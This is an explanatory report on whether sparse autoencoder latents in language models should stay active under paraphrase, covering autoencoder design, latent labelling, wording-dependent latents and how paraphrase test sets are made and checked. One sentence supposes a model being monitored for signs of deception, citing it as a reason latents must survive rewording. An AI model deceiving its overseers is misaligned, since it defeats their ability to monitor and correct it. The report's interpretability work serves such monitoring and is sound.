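# Should sparse autoencoder latents be invariant to paraphrase?

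## What are sparse autoencoder latents, and what would paraphrase invariance mean for them?

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network trained on a language model's internal activations, the lists of numbers the model computes as it processes text. The autoencoder converts each list into a much longer one in which almost every entry is zero. Each entry in the longer list is a latent. Researchers examine the texts on which a latent is above zero, give it a short label such as "political leaders", and then use it to explain, monitor or steer the model.

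Paraphrase invariance is a proposed test of sparse autoencoder latents. If a latent is active on a text, it should stay active when someone rewords the text without changing its meaning. This requirement seems fair for a latent for politicians but odd for a latent for the prefix "ex-", which should become inactive when the rewording removes the prefix.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

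A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so "ex-secretary" might become "ex", "-" and "secretary". The model turns each token into a vector, called an embedding, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this process as a running sum, in which each layer computes something from the current vector at a token's position and adds the result to that vector. After any layer, the vector equals the original embedding plus the outputs of all the layers so far. This sum is called the residual stream. Attention layers also copy information between positions, so the vector at the last word of a sentence can hold information about the sentence's subject. Information added to the residual stream stays there unless a later layer removes it.

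In GPT-2 small, an old model that interpretability researchers still use, this vector has 768 entries. Language models keep track of far more properties of text than that. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) showed that small networks can represent more features than they have dimensions by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap. Some overlap is unavoidable because a space has only as many mutually perpendicular directions as dimensions (*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, 2026). The overlap does little harm when few features are present at once, but it makes the individual units of a network hard to interpret. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a single neuron that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

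### From activations to latents

The autoencoder is an attempt to undo this mixing. It rests on the assumption that each activation vector is roughly a sum of a few directions drawn from a large dictionary, and training has to find the dictionary. Write *x* for an activation vector with *n* entries, and *M* for the number of latents, which is usually much larger than *n*. The encoder and the decoder are

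$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The encoder computes a score for each latent *i* by taking a weighted sum of the entries of *x* and adding a constant. The function σ then sets most scores to zero, and its output for latent *i* is the latent's activation, $f_i(x)$. The decoder multiplies each activation by a fixed vector $d_i$, the *i*-th column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, and adds the products to $b_{\text{dec}}$ to get a reconstruction, $\hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i$.

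Training usually minimises a loss with two parts:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda\, S(f(x)).$$

The squared error pushes the reconstruction towards the original vector. The term *S* grows as more latents switch on, and λ sets its weight. Without a term like *S*, the problem has no unique answer, because with more directions than dimensions, countless combinations add up to the same vector. The loss has no term for meaning, so training favors any latent that helps reconstruct activation vectors while keeping *S* low, whether it tracks a topic, a word or a comma.

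Many papers call latents "features". *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), which documents autoencoders that Google released for its Gemma 3 models, uses "latent" for the learned direction and "feature" for the property that the language model is supposed to represent. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak, 2026) makes the same distinction, which is useful because a latent can be a poor match for the feature that people take it to represent.

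### Which latents count as active

Three versions of σ are in common use, and they respond differently to a small change in the input.

Bricken and colleagues used the ReLU, which turns negative scores into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The ReLU alone keeps too many latents on, so they added an L1 penalty, the sum of all activations. Because this penalty depends on the strength of the activations as well as their number, it also shrinks every activation below its proper value. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, illustrate the difficulty with a latent whose score is high when its feature is present and low, though sometimes still positive, when the feature is absent. A ReLU lets these false positives through. Lowering the latent's constant removes them, but it also understates all the true activations.

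Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, replaced the sparsity penalty with a TopK rule, which keeps the *k* largest scores and sets the rest to zero. The loss then needs only the reconstruction error, because *k*, the active budget, controls sparsity directly. Whether a latent is active therefore depends on the other latents' scores as well as its own. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, point out that a latent can turn off while the evidence for it is still present, because other latents now score higher. (They also apply a ReLU after TopK, so an active latent in their autoencoders must have a positive score as well as rank in the top *k*.) Bolik and colleagues add that when the number of active latents is fixed, any latent that turns on must replace another.

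Rajamanoharan and colleagues proposed JumpReLU, a rule that gives each latent its own threshold θ. A score above θ passes unchanged, and a score below it becomes zero. The penalty is L0, the number of active latents regardless of their strength. This count changes in steps, so it has no slope for training to follow. Training instead uses an approximate slope in a narrow window around the threshold. BatchTopK, a hybrid, keeps only the highest scores across a whole batch of inputs. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) treats it as a JumpReLU with one threshold for all latents.

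Suppose a rewording lowers a latent's score from 1.05 to 0.95. With a ReLU, its activation also falls by 0.1. With a JumpReLU and a threshold of 1, its activation falls from 1.05 to 0. With TopK, the latent may stay in the top k if the other scores fell too, but it may drop out if a few of them rose. The same small shift inside the language model can therefore slightly change a latent's activation or turn it off, depending on the autoencoder's activation function.

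An autoencoder's width, *M*, is its total number of latents, and its L0 (the same count that the penalty uses) is the number active on a typical token. Bricken and colleagues trained autoencoders with widths from 512 to 131,072 on a layer of 512 neurons, and Gao and colleagues went up to 16 million on GPT-4. The autoencoders of McDougall and colleagues have between about 16,000 and one million latents, with target L0 values from 10 to 150. Google's model card, *gemma scope 2 4b it*, recommends a width of 64,000 or 256,000 and an L0 of 30 to 60 for most purposes, so fewer than one latent in a thousand is active at a time. *Sparse but Wrong*, however, puts the correct L0 for one layer of Gemma-2-2b at around 200 to 250, while most open-source autoencoders have an L0 below 100. Whether a latent is in a sentence's active set, meaning the latents above zero on it, therefore depends partly on the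 width and L0 chosen for the autoencoder.

### How latents get their labels

A sparse autoencoder's latents come without descriptions, and there are far too many for people to label by hand. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe the usual way to label them automatically. A researcher collects texts on which a latent has a high value and texts on which it has a low one. The researcher then shows both groups to a language model, asks what the high group has in common, and uses the answer as the label. To grade the label, the researcher has a language model mark which texts in a set contain the concept, then checks how well the marks agree with the latent's actual values.

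Some of the resulting labels describe meaning and some describe form. The examples Peng and colleagues reproduce include a latent labelled "Byzantine Empire", with activating passages in English, French and Spanish, and another labelled as something that ends in "it". Neuronpedia, a public directory of latents, provides such labels for the Gemma autoencoders. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, used Neuronpedia labels written by Claude Sonnet and Gemini Flash Lite. For one latent at layer 53 of Gemma-3-27B, Sonnet wrote "political leaders" and Gemini wrote "political leaders or figures".

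A latent's label can fit the examples it was based on and still be wrong on other text. Gao and colleagues describe a unit that activates at the end of "don't stop" or "can't stop". An explanation that covers every instance of "stop" gets a high score for this unit, because the scoring method gives most weight to catching true cases and little to avoiding false ones. Labels can also overstate the range of text a latent responds to. Karne treats a content label as an implicit prediction that the latent will respond to the content however it is written. That prediction failed for the "political leaders" latent on a news sentence about a leader addressing developing countries. The latent activated on the sentence in English, Russian and Latin-script Serbian, but not on the same Serbian words in Cyrillic.

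### Four things that could stay the same

"The ex-secretary of state was greeted by voters at a rally" can be paraphrased as "Voters greeted the former secretary of state at a rally". This pair is loosely adapted from one that Huang and colleagues used. A sparse autoencoder might have one latent for the word "ex-", one for the passive voice and one for politicians. The table gives made-up activations for these three latents working correctly, and for a faulty version of the politicians latent. A label counts as true if its latent is active when the text contains what the label names and inactive when it doesn't.

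| Latent | Original | Paraphrase | Stays on? | Label true of both texts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the word "ex-" | 3.0 | 0 | no | yes |
| passive voice | 2.0 | 0 | no | yes |
| politicians | 4.0 | 2.5 | yes | yes |
| politicians, faulty | 4.0 | 0 | no | no |

"Invariance" can mean that a single latent stays active when a text is paraphrased. Most of the argument concerns this version, which is usually measured by a retention rate, the probability that a latent active on a text is also active on a paraphrase of it. The idea grew out of *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025), in which a language model writes new texts similar to a latent's activating examples, and the score is the share of those texts that activate the latent. The paraphrase version is narrower, because similar texts need not mean the same thing. In the table, only the working politicians latent passes.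 The "ex-" and passive-voice latents fail, as they should. If the "ex-" latent had stayed active for "former", it would have passed, but that would have shown that its label was wrong.

A stricter reading also requires the latent to activate at the same strength. The politicians latent drops from 4.0 to 2.5, so an alarm set at 3 would miss the paraphrase. The drop may be justified, since the paraphrase mentions the voters before the politician, or it may not be. A latent that activated at the same strength on every text would pass both this test and the previous one but be useless, so we need to measure selectivity as well as retention. Selectivity is the degree to which a latent stays inactive where it should.

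Paraphrase invariance could also mean that the whole set of active latents stays the same. Even a perfect autoencoder would fail this test. The latents for "ex-" and the passive voice turn off, those for "former" and the active voice may turn on, and the two sentences share only one of the five latents involved. Complete invariance would also be undesirable. If both sentences produced identical activations, the decoder would return the same reconstruction for two different vectors, and by the triangle inequality at least one vector would be reconstructed with an error of at least half the distance between them. Wherever the language model's own activations encode the wording, an autoencoder that ignores it reconstructs them less accurately. High overlap guarantees little about any particular latent. Two sentences might share 49 of 50 active latents, and the missing one might be the politicians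 latent that an auditor was monitoring.

An auditor relies on the label staying true, which is a separate property from the others. In the table, the "ex-" latent and the faulty politicians latent both activate on the original and not on the paraphrase. Only the politicians latent is broken, but the activations alone don't show this. The label may also be at fault. If "don't stop" were reworded as "never stop", the unit that Gao and colleagues describe might well not activate. Someone who trusted the label "stop" would call the unit fragile, when its real trigger was no longer in the text.

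### A requirement on which units?

Huang and colleagues treat survival under paraphrase as a basic requirement for a unit of analysis. If an explanation, an audit or an intervention depends on a latent, they argue, that latent should remain available when the wording changes but the meaning doesn't. Someone monitoring a model for signs of deception, for example, can't choose how the deception is worded. But they concede that some of the rarer latents may serve to encode lexical or syntactic details, and they call their measure a reliability probe, not "a semantic oracle".

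An older standard does not require latents to track meaning. Bricken and colleagues wanted to be able to describe when each unit is active, in a way that holds up on diverse data, and to find that the unit's effects on later layers fit the description. A latent that activates on the passive voice could meet this standard completely. If a latent stops activating when a text is paraphrased, the only problem by this standard is that someone may have described the latent wrongly.

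The concession matters more than it may seem to, because Huang and colleagues group latents by how often they fire and not by what they encode. In one of their pairs, a sentence beginning "Former secretary of state Hillary Clinton" becomes one about "the ex-secretary of state", and the latent ranked 128th and last drops out. They identify it only by its index, 10520. It may have encoded something about Clinton that should have survived the paraphrase, or it may have encoded the word "Former" and correctly stopped firing when that word was removed. They also caution that latents this close to the cutoff often have scores of zero or less, in which case this one was never active. A retention rate taken over all latents doesn't distinguish real losses from latents that correctly stopped firing.

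Karne deals with this by having a language model sort the labels, then applying the test only to latents whose labels describe content. This is closer to what the requirement needs, but it relies on labels that come from the examples that activate a latent most strongly, where topic and wording tend to occur together. If all those examples are about an ex-president or an ex-minister, the labels "former politicians" and "the prefix ex-" both fit.

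## Why do many latents depend on wording?

A language model predicts the next token, which depends on how a sentence is phrased as well as on what it means. For example, "the committee" usually takes "has", while "the committee's members" takes "have", even if both sentences report the same vote. The model's activations must therefore carry information about wording, and an autoencoder trained to reconstruct them will learn latents for it. A form latent's activity depends on tokens, spelling, syntax, position or style, while a meaning latent's activity depends on the content of a text, however it is phrased.

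### What the activations contain

*Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) studies the "has" and "have" case. It treats latents as links in a causal chain that ends in the probability of a singular or plural verb. Position matters for a similar reason. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, point out that a model must track its position in a sentence to predict the period at the end.

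In principle, activations preserve every detail of the wording. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that in standard language models, two different texts almost surely produce different vectors at the last token. Exact ties require contrived weights, such as identical embeddings for two words. They found no ties in billions of comparisons on six models. They also wrote an algorithm that recovers the exact text from one layer's vectors by trying candidate tokens at each position until one reproduces the vector there. Two paraphrases therefore almost surely have different activations, although the theorem doesn't establish how far apart they are.

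The most recent words account for much of each vector. Dooms and Wilhelm (2025), in *Tokenized SAEs*, compared the vectors at the end of 38,000 prompts with the vectors the model computes for single tokens on their own. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones, was very high in every model and layer they tried, and the prompt's own final token was often close to the best match. In GPT-2 small, the last three tokens alone usually gave an adequate approximation of the full vector. A paraphrase that changes those tokens can therefore change the vector a lot.

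### What total invariance would cost

An autoencoder that gave two paraphrases exactly the same latent activations would have to use one reconstruction, *r*, for both of their activation vectors, *h* and *h′*. Training minimises squared error, so the useful bound is one on squared error. (The derivation is this report's own.) Let *m* be the midpoint of *h* and *h′*. The two vectors lie at equal distances on opposite sides of *m*, so the cross terms cancel:

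$$\lVert h-r\rVert^2+\lVert h'-r\rVert^2=\tfrac12\lVert h-h'\rVert^2+2\lVert r-m\rVert^2\;\ge\;\tfrac12\lVert h-h'\rVert^2.$$

The best shared reconstruction of two vectors is their midpoint, which leaves a summed squared error of half the squared distance between them. For two vectors of length 1 with a cosine similarity of 0.9, the squared distance is 2 − 2(0.9) = 0.2, so the summed squared error is at least 0.1, or an average of 0.05 per vector.

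With *n* paraphrases, the best shared reconstruction is their mean, and the average error satisfies

$$\frac1n\sum_{i}\lVert h_i-r\rVert^2\;\ge\;\frac1{n^2}\sum_{i<j}\lVert h_i-h_j\rVert^2.$$

If every pair of unit vectors has a cosine of 0.9, the right-hand side is 0.1 × (*n* − 1)/*n*. That gives 0.05 for two paraphrases, 0.09 for ten and almost 0.1 for a very large set.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained TopK autoencoders on a middle layer of GPT-2. With 64 active latents, these explained about 89% of the variance in the activations, leaving 11% unexplained. At a cosine of 0.9, an autoencoder that ignored wording completely would have an error of 0.1 from wording alone. The variance of unit vectors is at most 1, so this error would be at least a tenth of the variance, or nearly all of that 11%. The 0.9 is only an illustration,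 and at a cosine of 0.99 the error would be ten times smaller.

The bound applies only when all the latent activations are identical. A single latent for politicians can have the same value on both texts while other latents account for the difference. The same latents could even be active on both texts, if changes in their strengths were enough to reproduce both vectors. The bound also doesn't show that an autoencoder needs latents devoted to form, because small changes in many meaning latents might account for the difference.

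### Why common tokens get their own latents

Dedicated form latents seem to arise because some tokens are so common. Dooms and Wilhelm point out that some short token sequences occur in training text more than a million times as often as a typical sequence. A latent that helps reconstruct "the" lowers the loss at every "the", while a latent for a rare topic seldom lowers it. Consistent with this explanation, the autoencoders they examined reconstructed common tokens more accurately than rare ones.

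They then tested the explanation by adding a lookup table to the autoencoder, with one vector for each token in the vocabulary, so that the decoder could get the token's contribution from the table instead of the latents. These autoencoders matched the reconstruction quality of ordinary ones with about 25% fewer active latents, and fewer than 5% of their latents responded to any single token on its own. In a blind rating of 20 latents per autoencoder, on a scale from 1 (single tokens) to 5 (deep semantics), the average for TopK rose from 1.7 to 3.0. They acknowledge that the sample is small, but the test is informative because removing the proposed cause also removed most of the token latents.

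As early as 2023, Bricken and colleagues reported many "token-in-context" latents, each of which responds to one token in one kind of text, such as "the" in mathematics or "<" in HTML. One of their dictionaries had over a hundred latents that mainly responded to "the" in different contexts. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) lists more than a dozen for "the" in a more recent public autoencoder. These latents are less redundant than they look, because what follows "the" depends on the subject. The latent for "the" in mathematical prose raises the probability of words like "denominator", and a narrower one for machine learning raises "dataset" and "classifier".

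A larger dictionary can divide a token's uses more finely. In their smaller dictionaries, Bricken and colleagues found latents that seemed to fire on every instance of one token, such as a "P" at the start of a word. In larger dictionaries, they instead found many latents that fired on "P" in different contexts.

A token-in-context latent depends on both wording and subject, which makes it easy to misjudge. If "The remainder is zero" becomes "Nothing remains", the text is still about arithmetic but no longer contains "the". A latent for "the" in mathematics should then stop firing, but this would look like a failure if the latent were labelled "mathematics".

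### How common are form latents?

Estimates of how many latents respond to particular tokens or words vary widely with the definition. Dooms and Wilhelm fed tokens to GPT-2 small one at a time and recorded which latents responded. They estimate that 35% to 45% of latents reconstruct common single tokens and almost 70% reconstruct common pairs. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, used the same family of GPT-2 autoencoders but looked at the 20 tokens that activate each latent most. They counted a latent only if one whole word and its variants made up at least 60% of those tokens and the second-highest activation was at least 30% below the highest. Only 364 of 294,912 latents qualified, or about 0.1%. With looser thresholds and word fragments allowed, 7,171 qualified, or 2.4%.

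Neither figure is a count of form latents. Dooms and Wilhelm's method would include a latent for politicians that responds to "senator" on its own, as it may well do, but that latent could stay active if "senator" were changed to "lawmaker". Such cases are likely, because they observe that less common tokens tend to share a latent with tokens of similar meaning. Cho and colleagues' definition leaves out form latents for punctuation, prefixes, syntax and position. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) uses a third measure and reports that 30% to 78% of top-ranked latents, depending on the setup, owed over half their activation to just 30 tokens.

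Even the narrowest token latents affect what the model does. Cho and colleagues subtracted individual latents' contributions from the residual stream and measured the model's score for the corresponding token. They tested 208 layers across seven combinations of model and autoencoder. In 178 of those layers, the score fell significantly more than when they subtracted the contributions of comparable latents.

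Latents that depend on grammar are harder to count because a grammatical category doesn't usually have a latent of its own. In *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space*, Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to predict a word's part of speech from its latents in Llama-3-8B. The classifiers did well for most categories, and a control with randomly assigned labels showed that they were not just memorising words. But the information was spread over groups of latents, and related categories shared some of them. A paraphrase that turns "they decided" into "their decision" may therefore change several latents even if none of them is a "verb" latent. Specific word forms can be easier to find in individual latents. In a worked example in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026), the top two latents on the word "growing" capture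 its "-ing" form.

### Latents that are active much of the time

Most latents are active on a small fraction of tokens, but some are active on 10% or more. Researchers call these dense latents and have often suspected that they are flaws caused by training. Gao and colleagues found that in each of their GPT-2 autoencoders, one of the densest latents marked the first position in a text, with its highest values there and much smaller, apparently meaningless values elsewhere.

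Sun and colleagues tested whether dense latents come from the autoencoder or from the language model. They took activations from Gemma 2 2B, removed the directions that the dense latents covered, and trained a new autoencoder on what remained. Hardly any dense latents appeared. When they instead removed the directions of an equal number of ordinary latents, dense latents appeared again. Dense latents therefore reflect something in the model's own activations.

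They sorted the dense latents into six classes but did not test paraphrases, so the last column of the table below is an inference from what each class responds to.

| Class | What its latents follow | Likely effect of rewording |
|---|---|---|
| Position | distance from the start of a sentence, paragraph or text | changes if lengths or order change |
| Context-binding | the current topic, which differs from text to text | small if the topic stays the same |
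| Nullspace | directions with little direct effect on the next token, some of which regulate the model's confidence | hard to predict |
| Alphabet | the first letter of the next token | changes when the next word changes |
| Meaningful-word | whether a token is a noun, verb, adjective or adverb | moves with those words |
| PCA | the direction in which activations vary most | unclear |

The classes come from automatic tests with chosen cutoffs. For example, a latent counts as a position latent if its rank correlation with the distance from a boundary is above 0.4. Some latents fit two classes, and together the classes explain less than half of the dense latents.

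Two of the classes don't fit neatly into form or meaning. The paragraph latents record form, but evidently ignore some changes to the surface of a text. They did not respond to line breaks that the researchers added purely for formatting, so they seem to follow real paragraph breaks. The context-binding latents follow content, but which content varies between texts. One of them followed facts about a casino in one text and healthcare in another. Sun and colleagues strengthened such latents while the model was writing and had another model judge which topic the continuation matched. The judgment was uncertain in about 2% to 5% of cases for the strongest pairs of latents when the examples came from the same text, but in 53% to 80% when they came from other texts. Such a latent might respond the same way to every paraphrase of one text and still have no label that applies to other texts.

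Dense form latents can also pass a paraphrase test just because they are active so often. Suppose a latent has a 20% chance of being active on each token, independently of the other tokens, and a researcher counts it as active on a sentence if it is active on any token. It would then be active on about 99% of 20-token sentences (1 − 0.8²⁰), regardless of their meaning.

### Latents that change between training runs

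Wording also comes up in research on whether latents are stable across training runs. Two autoencoders trained on the same activations can learn different latents if their weights start from different random values, which are set by a number called a seed. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) found that only 30% of the latents in a large autoencoder for Llama 3 8B had a counterpart in an autoencoder trained with a different seed.

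Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2 that differed only in their seeds. For each latent in one autoencoder, they counted how many of the other 95 had a latent with a similar decoder vector (a cosine of at least 0.7). They called a latent stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the others and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. About half the latents were stable and a tenth were unstable.

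They then compared the labels a language model had written for the two groups, keeping only those that predicted activations well. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of the unstable latents' labels and 11.3% of the stable ones', while "phrase" appeared in 4.1% and 32.0%, respectively. Typical unstable latents responded to words beginning with "Tro" or "wr", and others to punctuation or capital letters. GPT-5 could distinguish the two groups with 88% accuracy using only the labels.

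More form latents were stable than unstable in the comparison. It covered 6,547 stable latents and 1,020 unstable ones, so the percentages imply that about 740 stable latents and about 400 unstable ones had "substring" in their labels. One stable latent, for example, responded to words starting with the letter "L".

That latent also shows why stability across seeds is different from stability across paraphrases. The "L" latent reappears in nearly every training run when the seed changes, but within a single autoencoder it should turn off when a paraphrase replaces "large" with "big". A latent could also respond to a topic in any wording but appear in only one training run.

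### How token dependence changes with depth

Cho and colleagues found 364 single-token latents in GPT-2 small, with 331 in the first layer, 17 in the second and no more than four in any later layer. This concentration at the start of the network makes sense, because attention has had little chance there to bring in information from other words. In Gemma 2 2B they found single-token latents spread over all the layers, but they used a different method that could select at most about 1% of the latents in each layer, which explains some of the evenness.

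Latents in later layers still depend on wording, though over longer stretches of text. Dooms and Wilhelm found that single tokens accounted for more latents in early layers and pairs of tokens for more in later ones. Bondielli and colleagues' classifiers recovered parts of speech from layer 30 of Llama-3-8B, close to the output, although the earlier research they review places grammar mainly in the lower layers and more abstract meaning in the higher ones.

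The dense latents suggest that wording matters most at the two ends of the network. Sun and colleagues found latents for sentence position and parts of speech in the early layers of Gemma 2 2B, more conceptual latents in the middle, and latents that control the output at the end. The alphabet latents became dense only in the final layer, where the model is about to choose a word. Consistent with this, Cho and colleagues found that deleting a token latent in a late layer lowered the model's score for that token 13 to 30 times as much as deleting one in an early layer, whereas early deletions disrupted the following layers more. A paraphrase can affect token latents at both ends, because those near the input mostly record the word the model has just read and those near the output help determine the word it will produce.

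## How are paraphrase sets made and checked?

A paraphrase test provides evidence about a latent only if the two texts mean the same thing. If the rewording drops part of the content, a latent that turns off may be working correctly. Researchers therefore have to decide how much difference in meaning to allow, then write the paraphrases and check them.

### How much may the meaning change?

Some philosophers doubt that two different expressions ever mean exactly the same thing. Goodman (1949), in *On Likeness of Meaning*, tried to define sameness of meaning by what a word applies to. The simplest version of this idea fails for "unicorn" and "centaur", which differ in meaning although both apply to nothing. Goodman's solution, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* explains, was to also compare longer phrases containing the words. Not every centaur picture is a unicorn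 picture, so the two words differ in meaning. But the same method also separates "bachelor" from "unmarried man", because the phrase "is a bachelor but not an unmarried man" counts as a description of a bachelor and not of an unmarried man. A similar phrase exists for any two expressions, so Goodman concluded that no two are exactly synonymous and that likeness of meaning is a matter of degree.

A later reply, *A reconception of meaning*, objects that this proof in effect relies on phrases that quote words rather than use them, which Goodman had ruled out. Either way, similarity of meaning depends on which differences matter for the purpose. "Pat likes football" and "Pat liked football" are equivalent for a latent about football, but not for a latent about the past tense.

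Linguists usually accept approximate equivalence, and some definitions are very loose. *Task-Oriented Paraphrase Analytics* (2024) mentions one that covers any sentences appearing in similar contexts. Hirst allowed viewpoint, emphasis and evaluation to change as long as the two sentences' truth conditions were compatible. Bhagat and Hovy (2013), in *What Is a Paraphrase?*, also took a broad view and listed 25 operations that produce paraphrases. The table sorts these operations into four rough groups, each with one of their examples. Bhagat and Hovy were not writing about latents, so the last two columns are inferences from what each operation does to a text.

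| Kind of change | Example | Latents that should change | Latents that should stay active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical | "Google bought YouTube" → "Google acquired YouTube" | the token "bought" | company takeovers |
| Syntactic | "Pat loves Chris" → "Chris is loved by Pat" | active or passive voice, word position | affection |
| Discourse | "Pat said, 'I like football'" → "Pat said that he liked football" | quotation marks, first person | football, reported speech |
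| Inference | "Google is in talks to buy YouTube" → "Google bought YouTube" | negotiations, completed events | Google, YouTube |

In the first three groups, the latents that should change are mostly form latents. An inference also changes the content, so meaning latents may correctly turn off. Inference pairs therefore don't belong in a test of invariance, even though many linguists would call them paraphrases.

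Bhagat and Hovy also counted how often each operation occurred in 30 sentence pairs from each of two existing paraphrase collections. Substituting synonyms and changing function words such as "of" and "for" made up 74% of the changes in one collection and 49% in the other. Switches between active and passive voice made up 1% in each. We could learn a lot about latents for words from a test built on such collections, but very little about latents for syntax.

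They then applied each operation to ten sentences and asked two annotators whether the results were paraphrases. This gave 20 judgments per operation, so only large differences between operations are meaningful. The annotators accepted every case in which a verb became a noun, as in "interrogated" and "subjected to an interrogation", but only 30% of those that swapped a person for a device, as in "the pilot took off" and "the plane took off". They also accepted 95% of the pairs with approximately equal numbers, such as "at least 23" soldiers and "about 25". People who are asked only whether two sentences are paraphrases will evidently accept changes that are relevant to some latents.

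### GPT-4o paraphrases with a manual review

Huang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to paraphrase passages of web text, keeping the meaning and a similar length but changing the words and sentence structure. They set the temperature, which controls how much a model's word choices vary, to 0.7. Two paraphrases for each of 150 passages would make 300 pairs, and 295 remained after they reviewed the pairs by hand and filtered them.

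They trained autoencoders on some of these pairs, so they split the set by source passage, with about 147 pairs for training and 148 for evaluation. If they had split it by pair, an autoencoder might have done well on one paraphrase of a passage only because it had trained on the other. They also had a second collection of 1,712 pairs from 856 passages, which they did not use to make any design choices.

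The review removed at most 5 pairs in 300, or less than 2%. The second collection has exactly two pairs per passage, so the review either rejected nothing there or dropped both of a passage's pairs whenever one failed. Huang and colleagues don't report how many reviewers there were, what criteria they used or how often they agreed, so the low rejection rate could mean either that GPT-4o made almost no errors or that the reviewers were lenient.

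One of the pairs they print is about ad blockers, and it is easy to check by hand.

| Original | Paraphrase | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| "Ad blockers are often painted as the enemy of online publishers" | "ad blockers are frequently seen as adversaries by online publishers" | The original doesn't specify who holds this view, and "painted" hints that it is unfair. In the paraphrase, the publishers hold it and the hint is gone. |
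| "but sometimes things are more complicated" | "the situation can be more nuanced" | Nearly the same claim in a more formal style. |
| "AdBlock Plus, for example, just announced" | "For instance, AdBlock Plus recently rev" | "Just" suggests a more recent event than "recently". Both texts break off before the news itself. |

This pair is a paraphrase by Bhagat and Hovy's broad definition, but a strict reviewer should reject it because the rewording adds a claim about what publishers think. A latent for ad blocking should stay active, and so should a latent for the words "ad blockers", since both texts contain them, so this pair can't distinguish the two latents. A latent for unfair criticism might reasonably turn off. As with the earlier Clinton pair, the latent that dropped out of the top 128 has an index number but no description, so we can't tell whether it should have stayed.

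Two other printed pairs have similar problems. In the pair about Hillary Clinton, "a campaign rally" becomes "a rally", which removes some of the evidence for a latent about election campaigns. Another original ends with "her brother's favorite color was", and its paraphrase ends with "her brother's most cherished color was". Because both stop at the same point, GPT-4o probably received a truncated passage, and a reviewer can't confirm that two unfinished claims agree. This original also starts with the web page heading "Story highlights", which the paraphrase omits, so a latent for the layout of news pages should turn off.

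Huang and colleagues chose these pairs because a rare latent had dropped out of the top 128, so they aren't a random sample. Faulty paraphrases are probably more common among such cases than in the whole set, and they matter because a retention rate counts these cases as failures.

### Stricter rules and native speakers

Karne used stricter rules and had native speakers apply them. The set starts with 300 English sentences from FLORES+, a translation benchmark, with about a hundred each from news articles, children's books and travel guides. Claude Opus 4.6 paraphrased each sentence, with instructions to keep names, numbers and technical terms unchanged, to stay within 30% of the original length, and not to strengthen or weaken any claim. For example, "sometimes" could not become "often", and an "outbreak" could not become an "epidemic". Claude then translated the English paraphrases into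 Serbian and Russian, for comparison with the benchmark's professional translations of the original sentences.

Karne then filtered the candidates automatically with LaBSE, a model that converts sentences in 109 languages into vectors and is meant to give sentences with the same meaning similar vectors. Karne required a cosine similarity of at least 0.80 and had Claude try again when a candidate scored lower. Claude had to retry 97 of the 300 English paraphrases, but only 6 of the Serbian translations and 4 of the Russian ones.

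Two native speakers of each language then checked the results. Each judged 200 of the 300 pairs, including 100 that both judged. They decided whether the paraphrase made the same factual claim as the original and whether it read naturally. A pair failed on meaning if, for example, the paraphrase flipped a negation, changed a number or name, reversed a comparison, or swapped the subject and object. If a pair failed on either question, the speaker rewrote the paraphrase, and the corrected version went into the set.

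| | English | Russian | Serbian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted without changes | 96.0% | 90.7% | 70.7% |
| Corrected for meaning (some also for naturalness) | 11 | 10 | 74 |
| Corrected for naturalness only | 1 | 18 | 14 |
| Same decision on the 100 shared pairs | 100% | 89% | 77% |
| Cohen's κ | n/a | 0.21 | 0.40 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 1.0 | 0.87 | 0.63 |

Most corrections were small, with a median of one to two and a half words, depending on the language. But the similarity filter had already passed all of these paraphrases, including 74 Serbian ones that a native speaker then marked as wrong in meaning.

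The last two rows of the table measure the same thing, agreement beyond chance, and give very different answers for Russian. Both statistics have the form

$$\frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. On the 100 shared Russian pairs, both validators accepted 87, both flagged 2, and they disagreed on 11, so $p_o$ is 0.89. On average, each flagged 7.5%. Cohen's κ takes chance agreement to be what two people would reach by flagging pairs at random at these rates, which is about 0.925² + 0.075² = 0.86. That leaves little room for improvement, and κ comes out at 0.21. Gwet's AC1 uses 2 × 0.075 × 0.925 = 0.14 instead, which gives 0.87. Karne prefers AC1 because κ can be low when almost everything passes, even if the validators nearly always agree.

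That is a fair reason if we want to know how often two validators make the same decision, but it is less reassuring about whether they find the same faults. Both validators flagged only 2 of the 13 shared Russian pairs that at least one of them flagged, and 14 of the 37 such Serbian pairs. Karne explains the Serbian disagreements as mostly about whether a borderline paraphrase needed a minor fix, not about whether it had kept the meaning. That is hard to reconcile with the full set of Serbian corrections, since 74 of the 88 included a mark against the meaning.

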